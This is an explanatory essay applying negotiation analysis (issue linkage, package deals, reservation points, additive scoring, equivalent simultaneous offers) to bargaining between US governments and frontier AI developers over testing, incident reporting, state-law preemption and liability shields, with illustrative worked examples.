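# Package Deals and Issue Linkage in Negotiating Frontier AI Safety Commitments

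## Safety commitments and the basic terms of negotiation

Issue linkage is the practice of making agreement on one issue depend on agreement on another. It usually produces a package deal, a set of linked issues that the parties accept or reject as a whole. Diplomats and lawmakers have long used both tools, which by 2026 had also entered talks between governments and frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments want safety commitments from these companies, which are voluntary or legally binding promises to test, secure, report on or hold back their models. The companies want things that governments control. In the United States, the main one is preemption, a federal law overriding state laws on the same subject, which would give developers one national rule to follow instead of many.

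### Who negotiates, and over what

The government side has no single negotiator. The president and White House staff can ask companies for promises and order federal agencies to examine models, but only Congress can pass a federal statute, and its members bargain mostly with one another. Regulators usually come in later, to turn a law or an order into test procedures and deadlines. State legislatures act on their own, and each law they pass changes what a federal negotiator can offer.

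The earliest commitments were modest. In 2023 fifteen companies promised to conduct internal and external testing before release, invest in cybersecurity and safeguards against insider threats, label AI-generated content, and share information about risks and vulnerabilities (Akin, *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies*, 2023). The most demanding proposal of December 2026, a draft House bill called the SAFE AI Act, would go much further. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would place government evaluators inside the companies, require tests before a company uses a model internally as well as before it releases one, let the Commerce Secretary block release, and impose liability for unintended actions that models take against third parties. Officials could also limit how fast a developer's models grow in capability.

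A commitment to testing raises several separate questions. The company, an outside auditor or a government agency could run the test. It could take place before public release or before the company's own staff start using the model. A bad result could lead to a report, a delay or a ban. A developer may care a lot about one of these questions and little about another, which gives negotiators something to trade.

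### From pledges to draft laws

The first safety commitments were unilateral. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made theirs to the Biden White House in July 2023, and Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability made matching ones that September. The administration was preparing an executive order at the time and, as Akin noted, planned to pursue bipartisan legislation, so the companies had some reason to show goodwill early.

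Binding rules on frontier models came from the states, with California enacting a law in September 2025 and New York in December. Meanwhile, the federal government opposed some state regulation. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Justice Department intervened in a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order requiring agencies to design a voluntary framework for the most advanced AI models. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to selected partners. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause that the order must not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. OpenAI announced the same week that it would comply (Dent, *OpenAI will let the US government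 review its AI models before release*, 2026). Officials finished the framework in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

By then, Congress was drafting actual trades. Two days after the order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had a draft that paired a federal framework for AI with a three-year preemption of certain state laws. A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a stronger version of the same exchange. Their draft combined a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws, according to a Reuters report cited by Stan (2026)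 in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Two weeks later, the heads of six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. The accord might later become law, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

By early December, three bills were in play, the SAFE AI Act, MONITOR and FRONTIER. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would preempt stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. MONITOR would require approval before any release of an advanced model, which they say in effect formalises what the administration was already doing. If so, the distinction between voluntary and binding commitments had already weakened before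 Congress passed any legislation.

### When a deal is possible

A party's no-deal alternative is the best option it has if talks fail. Negotiation handbooks often call it the BATNA, or best alternative to a negotiated agreement. For a developer weighing a federal bill, that alternative might be to keep complying with the California and New York laws and wait for other states to act.

A party's reservation point is the least favourable deal it would accept rather than take its no-deal alternative. *Negotiation*, a Harvard Business School Press handbook, describes it as the point at which you plan to walk away. If a developer would accept 30 days of government testing but would prefer no deal to 31, its reservation point is 30 days.

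The zone of agreement is the set of deals that every party prefers to its no-deal alternative. If officials and a developer would both rather agree to three weeks of testing than see the talks collapse, a three-week deal is in the zone.

Suppose a government and a developer are negotiating only how many days the government may test a model before release. The government would rather have no deal than fewer than 14 days, because its evaluators could not finish, and the developer would accept up to 30. Call the government's minimum *g* and the developer's maximum *d*. The zone of possible agreement runs from *g* to *d* and is 16 days wide. If the parties settle on *t* days, the government gets *t* − *g* days more than its minimum and the developer allows *d* − *t* days fewer than its maximum. At 20 days these gains are 6 and 10, and at 26 they are 12 and 4. They always add up to 16, so one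 side can gain a day only if the other loses one.

Now suppose a new model shows much stronger hacking ability, and the evaluators need at least 45 days. The developer will still accept at most 30, so the zone is empty, with a gap of 15 days. Even with patience and good mediation, the two sides cannot reach a deal if they discuss only test days and neither changes its limit.

Negotiators can also miss a zone of possible agreement because neither side knows the other's limit. A developer that could accept 30 days has an incentive to say that even 10 would be ruinous, and officials who believe it may give up on a deal. *Challenging conventional explanations of international cooperation* (Sebenius, 1992) points to economic theory showing that when bargainers lack information about each other, rational self-interest can leave them with an outcome that both could have improved on.

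### Dividing a gain and enlarging it

The 14-to-30 case is a contest over a fixed amount, which negotiators call distributive bargaining, or claiming value. The parties can instead add an issue on which their priorities differ, so that there is more to share. The Program on Negotiation at Harvard applies this idea even to the sale of a used car, where buyer and seller can look for issues besides price.

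A developer that agrees to longer testing only if Congress also agrees to a single national testing rule has linked two issues. A bill that contains both and goes to one vote is a package deal. Logrolling, in which each side gives way on what it values less in return for what it values more, makes such a package attractive. For example, a developer that finds long tests irritating but conflicting state rules intolerable might accept longer tests in return for a single national rule.

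In the earlier example, the zone of agreement was empty because the government wanted at least 45 days and the developer would accept at most 30. The two sides could also negotiate whether one federal test should replace any separate tests the states require. If the developer would accept 25 extra days to get that, its maximum rises to 55. The government is reluctant to shut the states out, but if it would do so for 5 extra days, its minimum rises to 50. Any period from 50 to 55 days then suits both, provided the federal test replaces the state ones. The concession is worth 25 days to the developer, and the government needs only 5 in return for it. The net gain of 20 days covers the 15-day gap and leaves 5 to divide.

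Linking the two issues can easily fail to close the gap. If officials wanted 12 extra days for giving up state tests, the net gain would be 13 days, which is less than the gap. The calculation also leaves out anyone who is not part of the negotiation. State residents would lose the protection of their own legislature's tests, and that loss counts only if the federal negotiators choose to include it.

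The parties still compete over how to divide a larger gain. If a developer admits that a national rule is worth 25 days to it, officials may demand all 25. If officials admit they would give up state testing for 5, they can expect an offer of 5. Each side therefore has a motive to hide the preferences that would reveal the trade. Benjamin Franklin thought the worst outcome was for greed to prevent a bargain that was good for both sides, a remark Sebenius takes from an earlier book on negotiation by Howard Raiffa.

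Joint gains can come from differing priorities and, Sebenius adds, from differing forecasts, attitudes to risk and degrees of patience. For example, a developer may be sure that its next model will show no dangerous hacking skill, while officials doubt it. They could agree on 10 days of testing if the model stays below a hacking-skill threshold and 60 days if it doesn't. Each side expects the testing period it likes, so both may prefer this deal to a flat 30 days, and neither has to persuade the other about the model first.

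### Where negotiation analysis comes from

These concepts belong to negotiation analysis, which Sebenius (2012), in *Negotiation Analysis*, places between decision analysis (how one party should choose under uncertainty) and game theory (the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices). Raiffa, a mathematician who taught at Harvard, did most to found the field, and came to it partly through practice. Raiffa (2002), in *Decision Analysis*, recalls serving from 1967 to 1972 on the American team that negotiated with the Soviet Union and ten other countries to set up a joint research institute near Vienna. Raiffa directed the institute until 1975, then returned to Harvard and taught a negotiation course that graded students partly on their results in simulated bargaining. *The Art and Science of Negotiation* followed in 1982. Keeney, a former student and co-author, credits that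 book with establishing the discipline in the memorial tribute *Howard Raiffa*, and describes earlier knowledge of the subject as mostly art and folklore.

Sebenius traces the field further back, to works including Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and a 1965 study of labour negotiations in which Richard Walton and Robert McKersie separated distributive bargaining from the "integrative" kind, which enlarges the total value. Raiffa's book was the first overall synthesis. Sebenius then applied these ideas to the Law of the Sea talks, and he and David Lax systematised the approach in *The Manager as Negotiator* (1986). Lax and Sebenius (2006) date the systematic study of how differences between parties can shape a deal to Sebenius's work in the early 1980s.

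The method suits AI policy fairly well because it usually requires less certainty than game theory. In an earlier review, also titled *Negotiation Analysis* (1992), Sebenius explains that analysts advise one side without assuming that the other is fully rational or that everyone knows the structure of the game. They look for moves that change the parties' beliefs about the zone of agreement, and seldom try to predict a single outcome. Sebenius concedes that the approach, like game theory, does not explain where preferences come from. This matters when officials base their view of how much testing is worth partly on what developers tell them.

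### Why a statute is also a bargain

A company can decline to make a pledge, but it must obey a statute and has no vote on one. Statutes are still bargains, primarily among legislators. A bill needs a majority in each house and normally the president's signature, so when no faction controls all three, each must offer the others something. The Senate draft of September 2026 paired a power to block unsafe models with an override of state laws, so senators who wanted one could get it by accepting the other.

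Companies can't vote on or sign these measures, so they influence the bargain through the people who can. Trump had been due to sign a broader version of the June order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and technology industry leaders, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. According to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026), Trump himself was worried about the loss of America's technological edge. The calls may have caused the delay or merely reinforced a doubt he already had. An order is also easier to stop than a bill with majority support in Congress, though companies can lobby the president in the same way when a bill awaits his signature.

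Developers also keep some leverage after a law passes. They have the models and the staff who understand them, and they can sue, as xAI did in Colorado. Legislators who want a rule to work have reason to find out what the companies could accept.

A pledge needs a zone of agreement that includes the developer, but a statute needs one only among the people whose votes and signature it requires. Congress can pass a law that leaves a developer worse off than no law at all. The developer's reservation point then marks roughly where the company stops tolerating a bill and starts spending money to defeat it. The 45-day test, which could never have become a pledge on its own, could become law if enough legislators wanted it. The three December bills, which offer developers no relief from stronger state laws, are attempts of this kind.

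## Listing the issues and scoring what each side wants

A legislator choosing between a bill that only imposes testing and one that trades testing for preemption needs to know what else could be traded and how much each side cares about each issue. Most of these issues appear in proposals published in 2025 and 2026. Scoring them is harder because neither side has much reason to reveal its priorities.

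### What governments ask for

The broadest recent set of safety terms came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the developer Anthropic. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace for the industry as a whole. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) gives more detail. A company would have to assess the risks each time it began training a frontier model or put one to internal use, and disclose serious incidents. Officials could block internal training and use as well as commercial release, under a defined administrative process. A company would also have to wait before using a much stronger model to build the next one. *Top AI builders are telling us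 plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) puts the wait at 60 to 90 days.

Testing before release is the most familiar request. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, evaluate frontier models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that CAISI could not block a release under this plan, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The test would constrain developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. Amodei's version would let officials block a release. A negotiator who scores "mandatory testing" as one item would give both proposals the same score, so the power to delay a release should be listed separately.

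Incident reports are a small burden on developers by comparison, and officials learn from them about failures that testing missed. Amodei would send the sensitive details to regulators or independent evaluators.

Outside audits raise the question of who pays the auditor. California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, requires a state agency to designate qualified AI auditors. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an auditor may charge a market-rate fee to the company it assesses but may not accept payment that depends on the result.

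The next issue is the security of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who copies them has the model. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommended that developers protect their whole development environment against outsiders and insiders, test their own defences, and share the details with a designated agency. Developers also want to prevent theft, so the two sides may be closer on this issue than on any other and disagree mostly about cost and how much the agency gets to see.

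### Who the rules cover

Each of these terms also depends on which companies it binds, and the loudest objection to Amodei's plan is about this. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. As VandeHei and Allen report the argument, large labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, especially when they sell a single family of models, but companies that make many small custom models for business customers cannot. For example, a hypothetical compliance bill of $20 million a year would be 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion and all the revenue of a company earning $20 million.

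The force of this argument depends on the threshold. Anthropic's June proposal would have covered only models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and only if the developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. A company with $20 million in revenue and an ordinary research budget would have been exempt. Sacks had accepted part of the point in October, when a bill drafted by Anthropic was circulating in Congress. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". He objected that a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ operations would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, presumably because training runs keep growing.

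Much of the dispute is therefore about where to draw the line and whether it should move, and negotiators can bargain over both. A revenue floor or a computing threshold that rises each year would address much of Sacks's criticism, but it would also weaken safety. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, particularly ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards. A good threshold also wouldn't settle whether Anthropic's motives are pure. A rule can reduce risk and hamper rivals at the same time, and a negotiator can score both effects without deciding which one its sponsor intended.

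### What governments can offer

Preemption is the developers' top priority, and the Trump administration asked for it on their behalf. In March 2026, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* urged Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to bar states from regulating AI development. States would keep their general laws on child protection, fraud and consumer rights, their zoning powers, and control over their own use of AI. Preemption can thus vary by subject as well as duration, so a three-year override of rules on model testing is a much smaller concession than a permanent override that covers everything.

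The same document would stop states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful use of their models. Proskauer (2026), a law firm, compares this to Section 230, the federal law that keeps courts from treating online platforms as the publisher of what their users post. The firm adds that the proposal would not give developers full immunity, because states' general laws would still apply, and that the exact scope of the protection is unclear.

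Predictable review means fixed deadlines, published tests and a known procedure for challenging a decision. OpenAI's deadline for CAISI and Amodei's administrative process are both forms of it. Officials may overlook that they give up nothing by this concession only if the agency can finish on time. An understaffed agency with a hard deadline has in effect given up the power to test.

On power and land, the White House framework would speed up federal permits so that developers could build or buy electricity generation at their own sites, while protecting households from higher bills. It leaves the location of data centres to state zoning law. A federal negotiator can therefore offer faster permits and perhaps federal land, but cannot promise that a county will approve a data centre.

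Governments can use contracts to reward safety commitments or to require them. Proskauer mentions that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to raise their standards for buying AI. A government that buys a lot of AI can get some safety terms this way without passing a law, though only from companies that want its business.

Antitrust protection is the least developed offer. Developers that agreed among themselves to slow down could be accused of collusion, so the industry-wide pace Amodei wants may need legal protection or a statute that imposes it. Opponents see such coordination as the start of a cartel. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), published on the conservative opinion site The Patriot Post, makes this charge bluntly. The White House framework proposes antitrust relief only for copyright holders, which would let them bargain jointly for payment from AI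 companies and strengthen their position against developers.

Amodei's essay adds an item that usually belongs to foreign policy. It argues for pairing domestic rules with stronger export controls on chips, limits on China's remote access to data centres, and a crackdown on distillation (training a copy of a model on that model's outputs). For a developer worried that regulation will let Chinese competitors catch up, these measures may be worth more than any tax break or permit.

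### Trading liability for openness

Two bills would have exchanged liability protection for a safety term, but neither became law. The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, was introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2025. It would have protected developers from civil liability for errors their products make when licensed professionals, such as doctors or lawyers, use them to serve clients. In return, before deployment, developers would have had to publish a model card describing the product's training data, tests and limitations, and a model specification containing the instructions that shape its behaviour, including hidden system prompts and the guidance given to human raters.

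Under the bill, a company could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety and had to justify each redaction in writing. It had 30 days to update the documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new kind of failure, and lost the immunity if its delay caused harm. The immunity did not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. The Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis (2025), in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, denied that the bill gave AI "blanket immunity" and stressed that professionals would remain responsible for their advice.

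The RISE Act was a thin safety bargain. It would have required developers to disclose a good deal, but not to test anything or hold anything back. Its liability shield covered professional mistakes, whereas the dangers that frontier rules address come mainly from attackers who misuse a model or from a model that escapes its developer's control. The bill also drew little support. *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, a tracking page run by the American Institute of Physics, lists no cosponsors and no action after the bill's introduction.

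California legislators scaled back the trade that SB 813 offered AI developers before passing it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the March 2025 version, which gave civil immunity to developers whose models a state-approved private body had certified. By May the immunity had become a rebuttable presumption, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Courts would assume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the person suing proved otherwise. The law that passed in 2026 contains neither protection. It does not require any company to undergo an audit, and it treats an audit as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. The law keeps a system of approved auditors, but developers have much less reason to use it without the legal protection.

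The bill's history also helps with scoring because it shows that there are different levels of liability protection. A developer could get full immunity, a presumption in its favour, or only a piece of helpful evidence, and a developer that insists on full immunity may settle for the presumption.

### Turning the list into scores

With so many issues, each side can call everything vital. Additive scoring forces it to choose. The negotiator gives points to each possible outcome on each issue, and the value of a package is the sum:

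*V* = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

For each issue, *v* runs from 0 for the worst outcome still under discussion to 1 for the best. The weight *w* is the number of points that moving from worst to best is worth. Decision analysts call that move the swing.

To set the weights, the negotiator imagines a deal in which every issue has come out at its worst, then picks the issue they would most like to move to its best. That swing gets 100 points. If the next most valuable swing is worth half as much, it gets 50, and so on down the list. The negotiator then needs to check the scores against one another. If testing gets 100 and two other issues get 50 each, they should be equally happy to win testing alone or both of the others. If they prefer one of these outcomes, at least one score is wrong.

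Asking people how important an issue is gives worse weights, because they answer without considering what is at stake in the particular talks. Most officials would say that testing matters more than incident reporting. But if the parties have already narrowed the testing period to either 28 or 30 days, the choice between them should get very few points. Keeney, in *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992), warned against weighing objectives without looking at their ranges.

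Suppose a government and a developer have scored six possible terms, with zero meaning no deal. The numbers are illustrative.

| Term | Government | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing with power to delay release | +6 | −4 |
| Voluntary testing | +2 | −1 |
| Incident reporting | +3 | −1 |
| Permanent preemption | −3 | +7 |
| Three-year preemption | −1 | +3 |
| Liability shield | −5 | +3 |

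A package can include at most one testing term and one preemption term. The developer gains the most from moving from no preemption to permanent preemption, which is worth 7 of its 15 points across the four issues. The same change loses the government 3 of its 17 points. The government cares most about testing (6 points) and avoiding a liability shield (5 points). Three-year preemption gives the developer 3 points and loses the government 1.

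The two columns use different units, so +7 and −3 do not show that the developer gains more from permanent preemption than the government loses. Scores can be meaningfully compared only within a column. The developer would accept seven burdens the size of incident reporting to get permanent preemption, while the government would need only one benefit of that size to make up for granting it. Logrolling is possible because these exchange rates differ.

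Adding up points assumes that the value of one term does not depend on the others. Preemption does not fit that assumption well. Anthropic's June proposal opposed overriding state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as its own framework. On that view, preemption does serious harm when paired with a weak federal test and little harm when paired with a strong one, and a single score of −3 cannot reflect both cases. The usual remedy is to score the two linked terms as one item, such as "permanent preemption with mandatory testing", and add up the rest as before. The table scores each term on its own, so its preemption scores are averages over cases that a careful negotiator would separate.

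### Whose scores they are

The government column fits a legislator who worries about frontier risk and is reluctant to override state laws. It does not fit the White House, which asked for preemption in its own framework and would presumably give it a positive score. Preemption is not a real concession if both sides want it, but the administration would be bargaining well if it presented it as one and got safety terms in return. If it granted preemption at the start, it would lose its strongest source of leverage. Congress is less keen on preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, a vote Proskauer cites as the strongest evidence that sweeping preemption may be hard to pass. However, that moratorium came with no federal safety standard, so the vote is weak evidence of what safety terms would lead senators to accept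 one.

Developers also differ from one another. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei arguing that a federal bill should mostly set a floor, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that AI regulation should not weaken existing liability law. Taken at face value, these positions would put Anthropic far below +7 on permanent preemption and near zero on a liability shield. Amodei also fears that one company's defection could endanger the public, so Anthropic may see a benefit in a testing rule that binds its competitors, while the developer in the table sees only a drawback.

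Taking companies' stated positions at face value may give them too much credit, because a company loses little by opposing something that nobody has offered it. Still, a government that bargains with "the industry" as a single party will give some companies more than it has to, and may miss allies among the others.

### Finding out what the other side wants

Officials can fill in their own column but have to infer the developer's. People usually start by wrongly assuming that the other side's interests are the exact reverse of their own, which psychologists call the fixed-pie assumption.

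In *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation*, Leigh Thompson and Reid Hastie used simulated negotiations to study the assumption that one side's gain is the other's loss. They found it in participants' numerical estimates, ratings and comments made while thinking aloud. Many participants corrected the assumption as they talked. Those who missed or underestimated the chance of joint gain did worse than those who saw it.

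Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Social perception in negotiation*, found that negotiators who discovered the other party's interests early earned more than those who discovered them late. They also distinguished between two mistakes. One is assuming that the other side's priorities mirror one's own and that there is therefore nothing to trade. The other is seeing a conflict over an issue on which both sides want the same thing. The two errors appeared to be unrelated, so correcting one may leave the other in place.

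The second mistake is common. *Mythical Fixed Pie* (2017) describes a simulation in which Thompson gave pairs of negotiators eight issues to settle. The two negotiators had identical preferences on two of the issues, yet 39% of pairs failed to reach the outcome they both preferred on at least one of those two. The same could plausibly happen with the security of model weights. If officials demand it as a concession, a developer that had already meant to secure its weights may resist or ask for something in return.

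In an experiment reported in *They saw a negotiation*, neutral observers spotted compatible interests more often than the negotiators themselves did. In a second experiment, greater involvement made partisan observers less accurate and neutral ones more accurate. These results favour having a neutral reader, such as a mediator or nonpartisan committee staff, review both parties' lists before positions harden. However, all of these studies gave people scores and a few minutes or hours to use them. Lobbyists and legislators know one another far better than the participants did and have far more practice at concealment.

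A side that answers honestly when asked about its priorities risks being exploited. Negotiators can partly avoid this problem by making multiple equivalent simultaneous offers (MESOs), which are two or more packages worth the same to their own side, and letting the other side choose. The choice reveals priorities that the other side might never state. Harvard Program on Negotiation's *How to Use MESOs in Business Negotiations* recommends building three packages with a points system like the one above.

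*Multiple equivalent simultaneous offers (MESOs) reduce the negotiator dilemma* (Leonardelli, Gu and colleagues, 2019) reports six experiments comparing opening with several equivalent offers at once to opening with a single package offer. Negotiators who offered a choice got better results for themselves, partly because recipients saw the offer as a more sincere attempt to reach agreement. The two sides' combined results and the atmosphere between them also improved. It is unusual for one tactic to help with both claiming and creating value. However, the experiments tested first offers, so they are weaker evidence about talks that have already run for months.

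Officials could offer a developer a choice between two packages that are each worth +3 to them on the scores in the table. The first combines mandatory testing with permanent preemption. The second combines mandatory testing and incident reporting with three-year preemption and a liability shield. A developer that picks the first reveals that permanent rather than three-year preemption and freedom from incident reporting are together worth more to it than the shield, but not how much each is worth separately. The test works only if officials would really accept either package, because a developer that suspects the offers are a survey has no reason to answer truthfully.

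A developer's conduct is also evidence. Stanton reports that Anthropic already waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research on improving future models, and that it postponed training its next model from November to January. A company that does this unprompted can hardly call a two-week wait ruinous. It could still reasonably object to a 90-day wait, or to a wait that its competitors don't observe.

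### Rationing strong claims

A regulator that has to settle a long series of smaller questions can limit how often each side may call an issue vital. Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein proved in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2007) that such a limit can remove the incentive to exaggerate.

Suppose an agency and a developer disagree on two points of procedure. Each party values winning one of them at 2 and the other at 1, and neither knows which point the other cares about more. A rule awards each point to the party that claims to care strongly about it, and a coin toss decides if both or neither do. If nothing limits their claims, both parties will claim to care strongly about both points. The coin then decides both, and each party's expected value is ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5.

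Suppose each party can make only one strong claim. If the other party is honest, it is equally likely to claim either point. A party that claims the point it values more then has a three-in-four chance of winning that point and a one-in-four chance of winning the other, for an expected value of 1.75. Claiming the minor point instead gives an expected value of 1.25. Each party therefore does better by being honest if the other is, and both do better than when they could exaggerate freely.

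Jackson and Sonnenschein's theorem covers many independent decisions of the same kind. Each participant reports its preferences on all of them, but must report each kind of preference as often as it is known to occur. If developers are known to care strongly about a fifth of technical questions, a developer may claim to care strongly about no more than a fifth of them. As the number of decisions grows, the result approaches the efficient outcome that the parties could have reached if they had known each other's preferences.

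The headline issues in a federal AI bill are too few and too different for this to work well. The rules that follow a bill suit it better, since an agency may have to settle dozens of reporting deadlines, redaction rules and access arrangements. It could give each company a fixed number of priority objections and treat the rest as ordinary comments. The agency would need to know roughly how often companies have serious objections, and if it set the number too low, it would overrule some that deserved consideration. The theorem also concerns private preferences. Rationing objections can reveal which rules a developer minds most, but if the developer knows that its new model is dangerous and the agency doesn't, rationing won't reveal the danger.

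## Working out each side's reservation point

The scoring table gave both sides a score of zero for no deal, which assumes that nothing more happens after talks fail. But legislators may return with a harsher bill, a state may pass its own law, or a company may defeat a rule in court. A party's reservation point is the value it places on these prospects, and it should refuse any package worth less.

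### Putting a value on failure

A negotiator lists what could happen if the talks fail, scores each outcome on the same scale as the packages, and weights each score by its probability. Suppose only two things can happen. Either a later law passes, with probability *p* and value *L*, or nothing changes, which has value *S*. The no-deal alternative is then worth

*R* = *pL* + (1 − *p*)*S*

In the worked example, *S* is zero for both sides. Suppose the later law is worth +8 to the government and −6 to the developer. If negotiated now, mandatory testing and incident reporting with no preemption would score +9 and −5. The later law is a point worse for each side because the government has to wait for it and the developer has less say in drafting it. If the law has a 50% chance of passing, the government's reservation point rises from 0 to ½ × 8 = +4, and the developer's falls from 0 to ½ × (−6)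 = −3.

A package of mandatory testing, incident reporting and three-year preemption is worth 6 + 3 − 1 = +8 to the government and −4 − 1 + 3 = −2 to the developer. The developer would refuse this package if having no deal were worth zero to it, but should accept the same package if it expects to lose 3 without a deal.

The prospect of a law also rules out some deals. Mandatory testing with permanent preemption is worth +3 to each side, which was better than no deal when no deal was worth zero. The government now expects +4 from walking away, so it would refuse. The zone of agreement has moved towards the government and no longer includes some deals that favoured the developer.

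How far the zone moves depends on *p*, the developer's estimate of the chance of the later law. The developer accepts the three-year package only if −6*p* is worse than −2, so *p* must be above one in three. If *p* is above five in six, the developer would accept testing and reporting with no preemption at all.

| Chance of the later law | Government's reservation point | Developer's reservation point | Preemption the developer needs in return for testing and reporting |
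|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | Permanent |
| 20% | +1.6 | −1.2 | Permanent |
| 50% | +4 | −3 | Three years |
| 90% | +7.2 | −5.4 | None |

People tend to guess *p* as a single number, and they do better to build it from the hurdles a bill must clear. If the House, the Senate and the president are each 80% likely to approve a bill, it has about a 51% chance of becoming law. If the president is only 30% likely to sign, the chance falls to 19% and the developer goes back to demanding permanent preemption. (Multiplying assumes that the hurdles are independent. They are not quite, since a president may hesitate to veto a bill that passed easily.)

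The two sides may also disagree about *p*. Suppose officials put the chance of a later law at 80% and the developer puts it at 20%. The government then wants more than +6.4 and the developer will not go below −1.2, and no combination of terms in the table satisfies both. If they shared either forecast, they would have a deal. Differing forecasts about a model's abilities can help negotiators, as in the earlier example of a testing period that depends on the model's hacking skill, but optimism on both sides about what happens after a breakdown only makes a deal harder to reach.

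Expected value leaves out attitudes to risk. A company preparing to sell shares to the public may concede more in exchange for certainty, which lowers its reservation point below the calculated figure. The calculation also assumes that a deal prevents the later law. If Congress would pass the harsher law anyway, the developer gains little by conceding now.

### What each side can do without a deal

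State laws are the most reliable alternative to a federal deal for a legislator who worries about frontier risk. The California and New York laws stay in force if federal talks fail, and other states can add to them. The zero in the worked example already includes the existing laws, so only the new ones that failure would encourage belong in the estimate. The White House regards state AI laws as a burden, so the prospect of more of them makes failing to reach a deal worse for it.

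Governments can also enforce existing law. In September 2026, Trump posted that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Most of that power applies after the event, through prosecution or lawsuits over harm, so it is a poor substitute for a rule that lets an agency hold back a dangerous model.

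Executive orders are quick and need no votes in Congress, but a president can revoke one as easily as sign it, and cannot use one to create new penalties for private companies unless a statute authorizes them. Procurement can put strong pressure on companies that want the government's business, as the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic showed.

Developers can often benefit from waiting. A bill that has not passed when a Congress ends dies, and its sponsors must start again. Delay does a company little harm unless the next Congress is likely to write a harsher one. A lawsuit can suspend a rule for months even if the company eventually loses. Lobbying can lower the chance that a bill passes or soften its contents, so a developer with good access to the White House may reasonably use a lower *p* than an outsider.

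Self-regulation works as an alternative only if politicians accept it. House Speaker Mike Johnson accepted it in September, telling reporters that the companies could police themselves and did not need the government to slow them down. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, also wanted industry to go first, but suggested that Congress could later turn some of the companies' rules into law. On that view, a voluntary accord could become the basis for legislation, and a company that signs one may move the starting point for the next negotiation.

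### Making a limit believable

Each side has a motive to overstate its limit, like the developer that could accept 30 days of testing but called 10 days ruinous. Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) examines how such a self-serving claim could be made believable. In its example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants to pay no more than $16,000. Saying "$16,000 is my limit" proves nothing. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if the price goes higher. A price of $17,000 would then cost the buyer $22,000, more than the house is worth to them. A seller who can see the bet, and would rather sell at $16,000 than not at all, has to accept $16,000.

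The buyer gains by giving up the freedom to concede, but only if the other side can see the commitment and the buyer cannot quietly undo it. Schelling observed that officials bound by a statute are in a strong position when everyone knows the legislature will not meet in time to change it. Developers can bind themselves in public, for instance by telling staff and customers that they will never accept a certain term. Schelling also warned that if both sides bind themselves to positions that do not overlap, neither can retreat.

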